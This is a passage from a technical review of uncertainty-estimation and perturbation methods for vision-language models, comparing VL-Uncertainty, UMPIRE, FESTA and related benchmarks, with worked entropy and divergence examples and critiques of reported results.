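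Tran describes the same problem in current tests of language models. Each team writes its own code, so "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. The free software *perturber* defines 68 text changes with fixed names and settings. For rule-based changes, the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same result.

A fixed definition of a perturbation doesn't guarantee that it preserves meaning. Llama-3.3-70B classified all of the layout changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word-level changes. The test used just six texts.

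*perturber* also can't make whole-sentence rewording or translation repeatable, because it uses a language model for both, and the model may produce different text each time. Evaluators who use these changes need to publish the reworded questions, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did, so that others can run the same test and look for invalid items.

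## Choosing the strength of blur and rewording to detect wrong answers

Blur and rewording help detect wrong answers only at strengths that change wrong answers more readily than right ones. Zhang and colleagues combined the two in VL-Uncertainty and tried several strengths of each. Their results indicate which strengths are useful, though less reliably than they first appear to.

### How VL-Uncertainty flags an answer

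The method uses temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. The method has six steps:

1. The VLM answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer to check.
2. A program makes five blurred copies of the image, with radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 pixels.
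3. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, rewords the question five times at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5. Higher temperatures tend to give freer rewordings.
4. The VLM answers five pairs at a higher temperature than in step 1. The mildest blur goes with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest of each.
5. The small language model groups the five answers by meaning, putting two answers together only if each implies the other.
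6. The program computes the entropy of the groups and flags the original answer as wrong if the result is above 1.

The threshold depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper's formula leaves open. The code that Zhang and colleagues published settles it. In its demonstration, a model looks at a picture from the film *Titanic* and names the film as "Coco". The program reports an uncertainty of 2.3219, which is log₂ 5, the entropy of five answers with five different meanings. The method therefore measures entropy in bits, with logarithms to base 2. For three matching answers and two odd ones,

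*H* = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.37,

so the program flags the answer. The next table gives every possible split of five answers.

| Answers per meaning | Entropy in bits | Entropy with natural logarithms | Flagged above 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | 0.67 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | 1.33 | Yes |
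| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | 1.61 | Yes |

Someone who rebuilt the method with natural logarithms and kept the threshold of 1 would miss the 3/1/1 split.

If entropy is measured in bits, the threshold amounts to flagging the answer when the five replies have at least three different meanings. Shi, Yue and colleagues argue more broadly that the number of meanings dominates entropy scores of this kind, which therefore can't identify answers that vary but remain coherent.

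Under this rule, the program can't flag a yes-or-no answer unless the model also gives a third reply, such as "I can't tell", because two meanings can never produce more than 1 bit. For example, an answer passes even if the model replies "yes" three times and "no" twice.

The entropy also leaves out the original answer. If a model first counts three buses and then counts two in all five perturbed versions, the entropy is zero and the program accepts "three". A flip rate would catch this case.

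### Results at different strengths

Zhang and colleagues score the method by the share of questions on which it flags a wrong answer or accepts a right one. They compared blur strengths using LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 free-form questions in MM-Vet, a benchmark that tests a mix of visual skills. The next table also includes their results without blur and without any perturbation.

| Blur radii (pixels) | Question reworded | Correct verdicts | Questions |
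|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | No | 72.48% | 158 |
| No blur | Yes | 74.31% | 162 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | 75.69% | 165 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | Yes | 74.31% | 162 |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | 82.11% | 179 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | 76.15% | 166 |

This comparison appears to measure the dilemma directly. Combining rewording with the weakest blur gives only three more correct verdicts than rewording alone, while a medium blur gives 17 more and the strongest gives four more. The researchers attribute this to the steps between blur radii, arguing that small steps produce images too similar to bring out uncertainty, while large steps make the answers vary too much. But the maximum blur increases along with the step size, so these results can't separate the effects of the two.

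The row for radii from 0.6 to 1.0 fits poorly with a smooth rise and fall in score as blur increases. Its blur is stronger than in the row above, but its score is lower and equals the score without blur. This setting also shares three radii with the best one, yet replacing the other two, 0.7 and 0.9, with 1.2 and 1.4 adds 17 correct verdicts.

That is a large effect for such a small change. LLaVA-1.5-7B shrinks images before processing them, so a blur radius of 1.4 pixels in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide becomes less than half a pixel.

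The results for rewording follow the same pattern. The score was 76.61% at temperatures of 0.01 to 0.05, which should give almost identical rewordings. It fell to 74.31% at 0.05 to 0.25, rose to 82.11% at 0.1 to 0.5, and fell again to 78.44% at 0.2 to 1.0 and 77.52% at 0.4 to 2.0.

The standard setting appears to have been chosen using the same 218 questions on which its score is reported. Because the VLM's answers contain sampling noise, this favours a setting that scored well by luck. The published comparisons vary the blur, the rewording, the instructions and the pairing, and in each the standard setting scores 82.11% while no alternative scores more than 78.90%. The standard setting may really be the best, or one lucky run may have been reused as the reference in every comparison. Repeating the standard setting several times on new questions would distinguish these explanations.

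The pairing test suggests that the benefit of matching blur and rewording strengths was luck. When the researchers kept the same strengths but paired them in other orders, the score fell to between 72.94% and 75.69%. They argue that matched pairs range from easy to hard, while mixed pairs may all be equally hard and produce the same wrong answer every time. But the lowest score came from shifting the rewordings by one step. Four of the five pairs still went from easy to hard together, so by this argument most of the benefit should have remained.

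It is also hard to define when a change to an image and a change to a sentence are equally strong. Ta and colleagues measured how far each kind of change moved an image-question pair in a separate model's internal space. Rewordings moved it by 0.056 on average and image changes by 0.012, where 0 means no movement. They used their own perturbations, so the ratio may not hold here, but the difference shows that there is no natural reason for the third blur level and the third rewording temperature to be equally strong.

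### Why the best strength depends on the threshold

Even if the results are not due to chance, they mix two possible effects. Stronger perturbations may separate right from wrong answers better, or they may only raise the entropy of all answers, so that more of them cross the fixed threshold.

Suppose a stronger blur makes the method flag another 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which doesn't improve its ability to tell them apart. For a model that is wrong on 75% of questions, the method gains 7.5 points on wrong answers and loses 2.5 on right ones, so its score rises by 5 points. For a model that is right on 75% of questions, the same blur lowers the score by 5. The apparent best strength would differ between the two models even if blur affected their answers in the same way.

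GAVIE, a rival method in the comparison, uses a stronger VLM to mark each answer. On MM-Vet, its verdicts were right for only 23.39% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, probably because it accepted almost all of them and most were wrong. Reversing every verdict would have given 76.61%, better than the 72.48% from repeated sampling. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions, the reversed verdicts would have beaten VL-Uncertainty for five of ten models.

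Computing an AUROC for each strength would avoid this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on where the evaluator sets the threshold. A stronger blur that raised every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Does preserving meaning explain the result?

Zhang and colleagues say blur works because it preserves the image's meaning. They compared blur with other image changes, labelling each as preserving or altering meaning.

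| Image change | Their label | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Preserves meaning | 82.11% |
| Sharpening | Preserves meaning | 74.31% |
| Gaussian noise | Preserves meaning | 73.85% |
| Random black pixels | Preserves meaning | 73.85% |
| Brightness | Preserves meaning | 72.94% |
| Black and white specks | Preserves meaning | 72.02% |
| Contrast | Preserves meaning | 71.56% |
| Shifting | Alters meaning | 72.02% |
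| Flipping | Alters meaning | 71.56% |
| Rotation | Alters meaning | 70.18% |
| Cropping | Alters meaning | 67.43% |
| Erasing a square | Alters meaning | 64.68% |

The changes labelled as preserving meaning did better on average, at about 73% excluding blur, against 69% for the others. But contrast scored below shifting and no higher than flipping, so the label doesn't determine the result. The labels are also the same for every question, even though whether a change alters the answer depends partly on the question.

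The blur score in this table is for blur combined with rewording, and the other rows appear to include rewording too. Rewording alone scored 74.31%, and blur was the only image change that improved on that, so preserving meaning may be useful but is clearly not enough. Each change also had its own range of strengths, and a better-tuned contrast change might have scored higher.

The results for the language model that writes the rewordings are also hard to explain. The score rose from 50.92% with a model of 0.5 billion parameters to 69.27% with 1.5 billion and 82.11% with 3 billion, then fell to 73.39% with 7 billion. The researchers suggest that the largest model adds unnecessary details. In their system, the same language model also groups the answers and decides whether free-form answers are correct. If they replaced it in all three roles, these scores don't measure the quality of the rewordings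 alone.

### Perturbing or asking the same question again

Asking the VLM the same question about the same image several times at a higher temperature can also reveal disagreement, and it takes fewer steps. The entropy of these answers, grouped by meaning, is called semantic entropy. VL-Uncertainty also samples its answers at random, so some of the disagreement it measures comes from sampling noise. Perturbation is worth its extra steps only if it reveals more than repetition does.

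Zhang and colleagues found a gain in correct verdicts for all ten VLMs they tested on all four benchmarks. Averaged over the models, the gain was 9.7 points on LLaVA-Bench (60 questions), 6.5 on MM-Vet (218), 4.3 on MMMU (825) and 2.6 on ScienceQA (2,017). Gains in all 40 comparisons are hard to attribute to chance alone, even though the models answered the same questions. But the gains were smallest on the two benchmarks with the most questions, MMMU and ScienceQA. Both are also multiple-choice, which may leave less room for perturbation to produce new answers.

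Ta and colleagues explain that repeated sampling can miss wrong answers because a model may be so confident in a wrong reading of an image that it gives the same answer every time, as with the bag it always called a "pouch". They took questions about ambiguous images that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and measured how concentrated the model's internal predictions were at each image token. They then split the questions into visually confident and visually uncertain groups.

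Repeated sampling gave high entropy only for the uncertain group. Altering the images slightly and pooling the answers raised entropy for the confident group too. This supports the explanation, but all the answers in the experiment were wrong, so the result doesn't by itself show that perturbation is better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

The same researchers argue that rewording adds the wrong kind of disagreement. They paired each rewording of a question with each altered image, collected an answer for each pair and grouped the answers by meaning. For each group they computed the share of answers that came from its most common rewording and the share from its most common image. If wording drives the differences between answers, the first share should be larger.

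This share was larger for all four models, including Qwen2.5-VL (54.3% against 38.8%) and Gemma 3 (37.4% against 34.6%). But the largest share of a group tends to be bigger when there are fewer sources, so the kind of change with fewer variants is likely to have the larger share. If both kinds had the same number of variants, the difference would mean that much of the entropy reflects the phrasing of the question. Ta and colleagues therefore perturb only the image. In VL-Uncertainty's own tests, though, blur alone scored 77.06%, 11 questions short of blur and rewording together.

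### A matched comparison on photographs taken by blind people

Wang and colleagues compared VL-Uncertainty with repetition, and only the inputs differed between the two methods. Both used five answers per question, the same decoding settings and the same language model to group the answers.

The questions come from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people who wanted to know something about them. Five crowd workers had given reasons why people might answer each question differently. From these labels, and with three experts removing unclear cases, the researchers built four groups:

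- 150 clean items have a usable photograph and a clear question.
- 150 image items have a poor photograph, usually because of blur, bad lighting or an obstruction.
- 150 text items have an invalid or subjective question.
- 122 cross-modal items have a question that the image doesn't settle, mostly because it could refer to several things.

The next table shows how well VL-Uncertainty and repetition separate a problem group from the clean one. Each cell gives the AUROC for VL-Uncertainty first, then for repetition.

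| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

VL-Uncertainty did worse in 14 of the 15 comparisons, even though most of the differences are no larger than the margin of error (about 0.05 for the first two models). One of the 14 differences is too small to show after rounding.

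This result doesn't directly contradict the forty wins, because Wang and colleagues asked whether a score detects a problematic input, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether it detects a wrong answer. Blur may also add little when the photograph is already blurred, but that can't explain the shortfall on the text items, whose photographs are clear.

How a method turns answers into a score may matter more than whether it perturbs the input. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy computed from ten answers and weighted by their probabilities reached 0.85, 0.89 and 0.80 on the three groups. The runs also differed in other settings, but the gap of around 0.2 between their scores is much larger than any difference between perturbing and repeating in the matched test.

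The researchers also found that on Gemma 4 12B, a much simpler measure, answer length, separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy from ten answers. The model declined to answer 71% of the questions with poor photographs and 3% of those with clean ones, and its refusals differ in length from its other answers. An uncertainty score that mainly detects refusals adds little for users, who can already see when the model refuses.

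### Whether uncertainty rises when the input gets worse

VL-Uncertainty applies mild perturbations to look for disagreement about the original question. In the other half of VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues instead apply strong perturbations to damage the question or image, then check whether an uncertainty score rises as it should.

They started from 900 clean items: the 150 from VizWiz, 150 from the visual question set VQAv2, and 600 about scenes from CLEVR, which are computer-generated and show simple coloured objects. They made seven kinds of image change, five kinds of text change and three kinds of cross-modal change. The cross-modal changes make a question ambiguous, make it about something the image doesn't show, or darken the part of the image it refers to.

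Each change was scored by how often uncertainty was higher on the changed input than on the clean one. Without ties, a change with no effect would score about 50%, give or take sampling noise. Ties count as no rise, so they can push that score below 50%.

The researchers therefore used sampling noise as the baseline, comparing two sets of five answers to the same clean input. The second set had the higher uncertainty 45% to 48% of the time, depending on the model. A perturbation counted as having an effect only if it raised uncertainty clearly more often than the baseline rate for the same model and dataset.

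This reference uses five answers per score, while the perturbed inputs have ten. As a stricter check, the researchers drew a new set of ten answers for each clean input and compared it with the old set in both directions. The next table counts results for four models. Each result covers one model, one dataset and one kind of change.

| Kind of change | Above sampling noise | Above noise in both stricter comparisons |
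|---|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 (70%) | 95 of 168 (57%) |
| Text | 61 of 120 (51%) | 51 of 120 (43%) |
| Cross-modal | 16 of 40 (40%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |

Some of the image changes were severe. Blur radii ranged from 5 to 15 pixels, so the smallest was more than three times the largest in VL-Uncertainty. Specks covered up to 60% of the pixels. Nobody measured how many questions people could still answer at these strengths. Where the damage erased the details needed to answer, the model should become more uncertain, so the increase doesn't measure robustness.

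The weak cross-modal result may be partly due to weak perturbations, because GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous questions and no person checked that they were ambiguous. To test this, the researchers used CLEVR scenes, where a program could confirm the ambiguity. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, for example, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" became "What shape is the metal object?" Such edits raised uncertainty more often than edits that kept the answer unique, by 28 percentage points for both Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which shows that the scores can detect ambiguity of this plain kind.

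The researchers made five mild edits that should not change the correct answer: light JPEG compression, a 2.5% crop on each side, a 10% brightness change, a change of punctuation or capitals, and a checked paraphrase. These edits had almost no effect on the uncertainty scores. With ties counted as half, uncertainty rose on 49% to 52% of items, within 2 points of sampling noise for every model. The stronger changes raised it on 62% to 71% of the same items.

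Mild perturbations may still be useful to VL-Uncertainty, which pools the answers to several inputs. If a model always answers "pouch" for the original picture and "bag" for an altered copy, the answers to each input have zero entropy. The benchmark would record no rise, but pooling the two sets of answers would reveal the disagreement.

The rise in uncertainty after perturbation also predicted new errors poorly. Among CLEVR answers that were right before the perturbation, the size of the rise predicted which became wrong with a median AUROC of 0.60. The perturbed input's uncertainty alone did better, at 0.69, so subtracting the clean input's uncertainty made the prediction worse.

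### UMPIRE, a score from the unchanged input

Lau and colleagues leave the image and question alone. Their method, UMPIRE, samples several answers to the original input and combines two signs of uncertainty, how far apart the answers are in meaning and how improbable the model considers them. For *k* sampled answers, the score is

*V* = *U* + *αQ*.

The first part measures spread:

*U* = (1/2*k*) log det(ΦΦᵀ + *εI*).

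Each row of Φ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents one answer. The program takes it from the VLM's last layer at the end of the answer and scales it, so each answer becomes an arrow of length 1. The determinant, written "det", is the square of the volume that these arrows enclose. This volume is almost zero when the arrows point in nearly the same direction and larger when their directions differ more. *I* is the identity matrix, and the tiny number *ε* prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero when answers are identical.

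For two answers, ignoring *ε*, the determinant is 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If the answers are similar and *c* is 0.9, the determinant is 0.19 and *U* is about −0.42. If *c* is 0.1, the determinant is 0.99 and *U* is close to 0. A higher *U* means the answers are more spread out.

The second part measures improbability:

*Q* = (1/*k*) Σ (1 − *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to the whole of answer *i*. On average, *Q* equals the chance that two independently sampled answers differ. If a model gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and "one" and "three" 0.2 each, that chance is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model is sure of its content, so for long answers the researchers adjust *pᵢ* for length.

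The weight *α* brings the two parts to a similar scale. The program sets it from the typical sizes of *U* and *Q* on a set of questions, without using the right answers.

The two parts correct for each other's weaknesses. If a model splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch", *Q* is high even though the answers mean the same thing, but *U* stays low because their embeddings are close together. Unlike VL-Uncertainty, the method also doesn't need a language model to group the answers.

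### How well UMPIRE detects wrong answers

Lau and colleagues compared UMPIRE with several other scores, including Eigenscore, which measures only the spread of the embeddings. They used LLaVA-1.5-13B on five image benchmarks and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B on the video benchmark Video-MME. The next table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA | Average of five image sets | Video-MME |
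|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Fu's generated questions | 0.751 | 0.528 | 0.648 | 0.672 | Images only |
| Semantic entropy | 0.835 | 0.709 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.731 |
| Eigenscore | 0.853 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| UMPIRE | 0.872 | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.812 |

UMPIRE had the highest AUROC on every benchmark in the table, and it worked on video without any changes. Its lead over Eigenscore was only 0.012, both on the image average and on video. Khan and Fu's method, the only one here that changes the question, did worst on all three named image sets and was barely better than chance on OK-VQA. This is evidence against its way of generating questions, but it doesn't establish whether a well-tuned blur would do better.

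To check that UMPIRE uses the image, the researchers kept the sampled answers fixed and recomputed the score after adding noise to the image, replacing it with a black one or removing it. UMPIRE became worse at detecting wrong answers, as a score that uses the image should. Eigenscore hardly changed, so it seems to measure how much the answers vary, largely regardless of whether they fit the image.

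UMPIRE's score also needs less tuning to flag wrong answers. The method rescales the score to run from 0 to 1 using a small set of unlabeled questions. The rescaled score differed from the actual share of wrong answers by an average of 0.075 across all benchmarks, compared with 0.214 for semantic entropy. A score of 0.3 means roughly a 30% risk of error, so a user can choose a threshold to suit the task, whereas VL-Uncertainty's fixed threshold of 1 bit doesn't correspond to a particular risk of error.

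### Time and access

For each question, VL-Uncertainty needs one original answer, five rewordings, five further answers from the VLM and up to 20 judgements about whether one answer implies another. Zhang and colleagues report that this takes 2.1 to 4.8 seconds, depending on the model, on two Nvidia H100 processors.

Once the answers have been sampled, UMPIRE's calculation takes about 0.0008 seconds per question. Lau and colleagues report about 9 seconds for methods that rely on outside models and describe the difference as up to 1,000 times, although these figures imply more than 10,000. Sampling the answers still takes most of the time. On VQAv2, two samples added about 0.3 seconds per question and gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the best score based on a single answer. Five samples raised the AUROC to 0.87.

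The saving depends on access to the model's embeddings and probabilities, which companies usually don't provide. The researchers passed GPT-4o's answers through LLaVA-1.5-13B and computed the score from that model's internal numbers. This beat the other methods they tested, including asking GPT-4o to state its confidence.

To measure the effect of such a substitution, they also scored LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers with other models. The AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.875, close to the 0.876 from the model's own probabilities. The estimates of error risk worsened more, because the substitute's probabilities partly reflect how the two models differ. VL-Uncertainty needs only the answers, so it works on any model a user can query.

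### Errors that a model repeats

UMPIRE misses errors that a model repeats with high probability. If every sampled answer for the bag is "pouch", the embeddings nearly coincide and the probabilities are close to 1, so *U* and *Q* are both low. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give faulty training data as one possible cause. Taking more samples doesn't help because they contain the same mistake.

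Perturbing the image can expose some of these errors, as it did with the bag, but it misses wrong answers that stay the same under every perturbation, such as those Rosenfeld and colleagues found. A perturbation strong enough to change these answers may also remove the evidence for correct ones. A method called FESTA instead changes the input so that the correct answer must change too, and treats an unchanged answer as a sign of possible error.

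## Changing the correct answer on purpose

*FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) estimates how far to trust a VLM's answer by asking the model altered versions of the question. Some alterations should leave the answer the same, and others deliberately change the meaning so that the answer should change.

### Equivalence depends on the task

If a photograph shows a cat on the left, mirroring it changes the answer to "Is the cat on the left?" from yes to no, but the answer to "Is there a cat?" is still yes.

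Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore define their samples relative to a task, the kind of judgement the question requires, and to an ideal model that always answers correctly:

- An equivalent sample poses the same task, and the ideal model gives the same answer as before.
- A complementary sample poses the same task, but the ideal model gives a different answer.

If the task is to stay the same, the subject of the question can't change. Replacing "Is the cat to the left of the car?" with "Is the car red?" may well change the answer, but the new answer provides no information about the old one.

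For questions about position, the equivalent samples include greyscale copies, mild blur, added noise, small shifts, slight rotations and rewordings of the question. Greyscale doesn't change the answer to these questions, but it would make "What colour is the nearest bus?" unanswerable. The researchers also tested audio models. Trimming a sound doesn't affect which sound came first, but it can affect which one lasted longest.

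Whether mirroring changes the correct answer also depends on the image. If the cat is in the exact centre, the correct answer to "Is the cat on the left?" is no both before and after mirroring, so the mirrored image is an equivalent sample rather than a complementary one.

Sometimes an evaluator can predict the new answer exactly. *SVQA-R1* (2025) mirrors the images in questions that ask a model to draw a box around an object. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a box that runs from 100 to 300 should run from 700 to 900 in the mirror image.

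Models can fail even the simplest version of this test. According to *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to a picture and its mirror image on 46.0% of 383 left-right questions, mostly "left" both times. Mirroring swaps left and right, so one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, and the model's accuracy over both versions can't exceed 77%. Testing only the original pictures could miss this, since a model that favours "left" scores well if "left" is usually correct.

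### From two kinds of sample to one score

FESTA does not require the correct answers. It uses the model's own answer to the original question, *ŷ*, to compare the model with two hypothetical ones: a perfectly consistent model, which answers *ŷ* on every equivalent sample, and a perfectly sensitive model, which gives a different answer on every complementary sample.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *q* is from another, *p*:

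*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

It is zero when the two are identical. The consistent model gives *ŷ* a probability of 1 and every other answer 0, so only one term of the sum remains. If *q*ₑ is the share of equivalent samples on which the real model answers *ŷ*, the first score is

*U*ₑ = 1 × log(1/*q*ₑ) = −log *q*ₑ.

For the complementary samples, the method treats all answers other than *ŷ* as one outcome, "changed". The sensitive model gives that outcome a probability of 1. If *q*ᵪ is the share of complementary samples on which the real model's answer changes, the same steps give

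*U*ᵪ = −log *q*ᵪ,

and the FESTA score is the sum *U*ₑ + *U*ᵪ. A higher score means less reason to trust the answer.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the cat to the left of the car?" It repeats "yes" on 14 of 16 equivalent samples, so *U*ₑ = −ln(14/16) ≈ 0.13. The complementary samples ask whether the cat is to the right of the car, and the model switches to "no" on 2 of 16, so *U*ᵪ = −ln(2/16) ≈ 2.08. The total is 2.21. If it had switched on 14 of the 16, the total would be 0.27.

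Judged on the first 16 answers alone, this model would look reliable, with an entropy of only 0.38. The second 16 show that it also says "yes" when the question is reversed, so it is largely ignoring the question.

Entropy can't measure how often the answers change, because it is zero when every answer changes and also when none does. When the researchers replaced their two scores with entropies, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.68 on one set of questions and from 0.88 to 0.54 on the other. VL-Uncertainty accepts an original answer of "three" even when all the perturbed inputs give "two". Comparing each answer with *ŷ* catches this disagreement, but *q*ₑ is then zero and *U*ₑ infinite, so a program has to cap the score.

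### Results on questions about position

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five open VLMs with 5.6 to 12 billion parameters. They used 143 questions from BLINK, a set of visual tasks that people find easy, and 100 from VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning). Every question had two options. For each question, they combined 14 image variants with 4 question variants to make 56 equivalent samples. They also made 56 complementary samples, so the method adds 112 model calls per question.

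The rival methods either measured how much answers varied under repeated sampling, altered images, reworded questions or a mixture of these, or prompted the model to state its confidence. In the next table, "best rival" means the rival method that did best for each model and dataset.

| Model | BLINK: accuracy | BLINK: best rival / FESTA (AUROC) | VSR: accuracy | VSR: best rival / FESTA (AUROC) |
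|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 80% | 0.71 / 0.81 | 74% | 0.66 / 0.88 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 0.67 / 0.77 | 60% | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88% | 0.86 / 0.93 | 95% | 0.65 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 71% | 0.64 / 0.87 | 68% | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| Pixtral | 78% | 0.75 / 0.90 | 76% | 0.68 / 0.91 |

FESTA won all ten comparisons. It averaged 0.86 on BLINK and 0.88 on VSR, while the highest average for any rival was 0.69 on BLINK and 0.62 on VSR. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to confident errors, which the rivals miss.

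Some of the figures are based on very few errors. Qwen2.5-VL got five VSR questions wrong, so its 0.92 depends on where those five answers fall in the ranking. LLaVA-1.6 got 40 wrong, which makes its figure more reliable, and it had the smallest gain on VSR of the five models.

Most of the 112 calls were unnecessary. FESTA still averaged about 0.84 on BLINK and 0.85 on VSR with only eight calls, four for each kind of sample.

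In practice, a user also needs a cut-off for accepting an answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, ranking measures such as AUROC can overstate the practical value of compute-heavy sampling methods. Bhattacharya and colleagues report no results at a fixed cut-off, so it is unclear how much of FESTA's lead would remain at one.

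### Reversed questions and mirrored images

The complementary samples in the main experiment all reverse the meaning of the text, for instance by replacing "in front of" with "behind". The researchers avoided the word "not" because language models often mishandle negation and would then fail for a different reason.

Reversing the question tests whether the model's answer depends on the question, but a model can pass without using the image. If it assumes that cats are usually to the left of cars, it will answer "yes" to "left" and "no" to "right" for any image. Catching this requires changing the image.

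Bhattacharya and colleagues mirrored the pictures in 20 left-right questions from BLINK. The AUROC was higher with mirrored pictures than with reversed text for Qwen2.5-VL (0.91 versus 0.59) and Phi-4 (0.98 versus 0.92), but lower for LLaVA-1.6 (0.57 versus 0.66). With only 20 questions, one or two answers can change these figures a lot, so the trial shows that mirrored pictures are usable but not that they work better than reversed text.

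A model's wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. If it mistakes the cat for the car, it will answer both the original and the reversed question wrongly, but the two answers will still differ, as they should. FESTA gives such an error a low score.

The opposite mistake can happen when the two relations aren't the only possibilities. If the cat is directly behind the car, the answer to both "Is it to the left?" and "Is it to the right?" is "no", so a model that answers both correctly looks insensitive to the change. This pair doesn't meet the definition of a complementary sample, because the ideal model's answer stays the same, but a program that swaps "left" for "right" would still produce it.

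A person therefore has to check the samples. The researchers describe their process as semi-automatic, with limited human supervision, and expect more complex tasks to need further work. They also restrict the method to multiple-choice questions. Having more than two options weakens the second score, because a model that switches from one wrong option to another is counted as responding properly.

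The choice of test items can also hide failures. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs and swaps "left" and "right" in the answer key, then keeps only the pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. This filter suits the paper's aim of tracing how a correct answer forms inside the model, but it would remove every failure from a robustness test.

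### Pairs of images with different answers

If both versions have an answer key, an evaluator can check that the new answer is correct as well as different. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 687 pairs of images in which the question stays the same and a small edit changes the answer. A program drew 515 pairs from templates and computed both answers. The other 172 are edited versions of pictures from a set of visual mathematics problems.

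Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both images right. The collapse rate is the share of pairs with at least one right answer in which the model gives the same answer for both images. Excluding pairs with no right answer separates a model's failure to update its answer from its inability to do the task.

| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
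| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 9.2% | 53.0% |

These figures imply that Qwen3-VL-235B got exactly one image right in about 46% of pairs, and that in three quarters of those pairs it gave the same answer for both images. Much of its accuracy on single images therefore came from answers that stayed the same when the decisive detail changed.

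Kimi K2.6 was only slightly more accurate per image but almost never collapsed. Its mistakes may be of a different kind. However, the scoring counts an empty answer, usually from a response that ran out of space, as neither correct nor collapsed, which understates the collapse rate of a model that often runs out of space.

A model that changes its answer at the slightest disturbance could also have a low collapse rate. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues tested five models with edits the same size as the decisive ones, but in parts of the picture that don't affect the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer on 96% of the decisive edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%, so a good part of its apparent responsiveness may be instability. The other three models changed 76% or 77% of their answers on decisive edits and 18% to 25% on irrelevant ones.

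*Grounding on Request* (2026) includes this control in its scoring. Each item gives a model an image and a text that contradict each other, with an instruction to rely on one of them. The model must answer correctly both before and after an edit to the source it was told to use to pass the first test. It must still answer correctly after an edit to the other source to pass the second. A model that changes its answers at random would do badly on both.

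As Zhu and colleagues altered more of the elements that determine the answer, models collapsed less often on both counting and spatial questions. Weaker edits are therefore the harder test when the answer is supposed to change, the reverse of what happens when it should stay the same. These collapses are the VLM counterpart of the invariance failures on handwritten digits.

The question's wording doesn't seem to explain these answers. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "How many legs does this animal have?" with "Count the legs of this animal", Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same count as before in 120 of 132 cases.

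Conversation history can matter more. Zhu and colleagues normally send the two images in separate requests. When they sent the edited image after the original in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed (77.1% to 76.6%). An evaluator who sends both versions in one conversation may therefore be measuring how much the model sticks to its earlier answer as well as how it uses the image.

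### Detecting a memorised benchmark

Changing the correct answer can also reveal whether a model has seen the test before. Developers train VLMs on web data, which may include public benchmarks. A model that has memorised the questions and answers gets a high score without needing the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Researchers call such a model contaminated.

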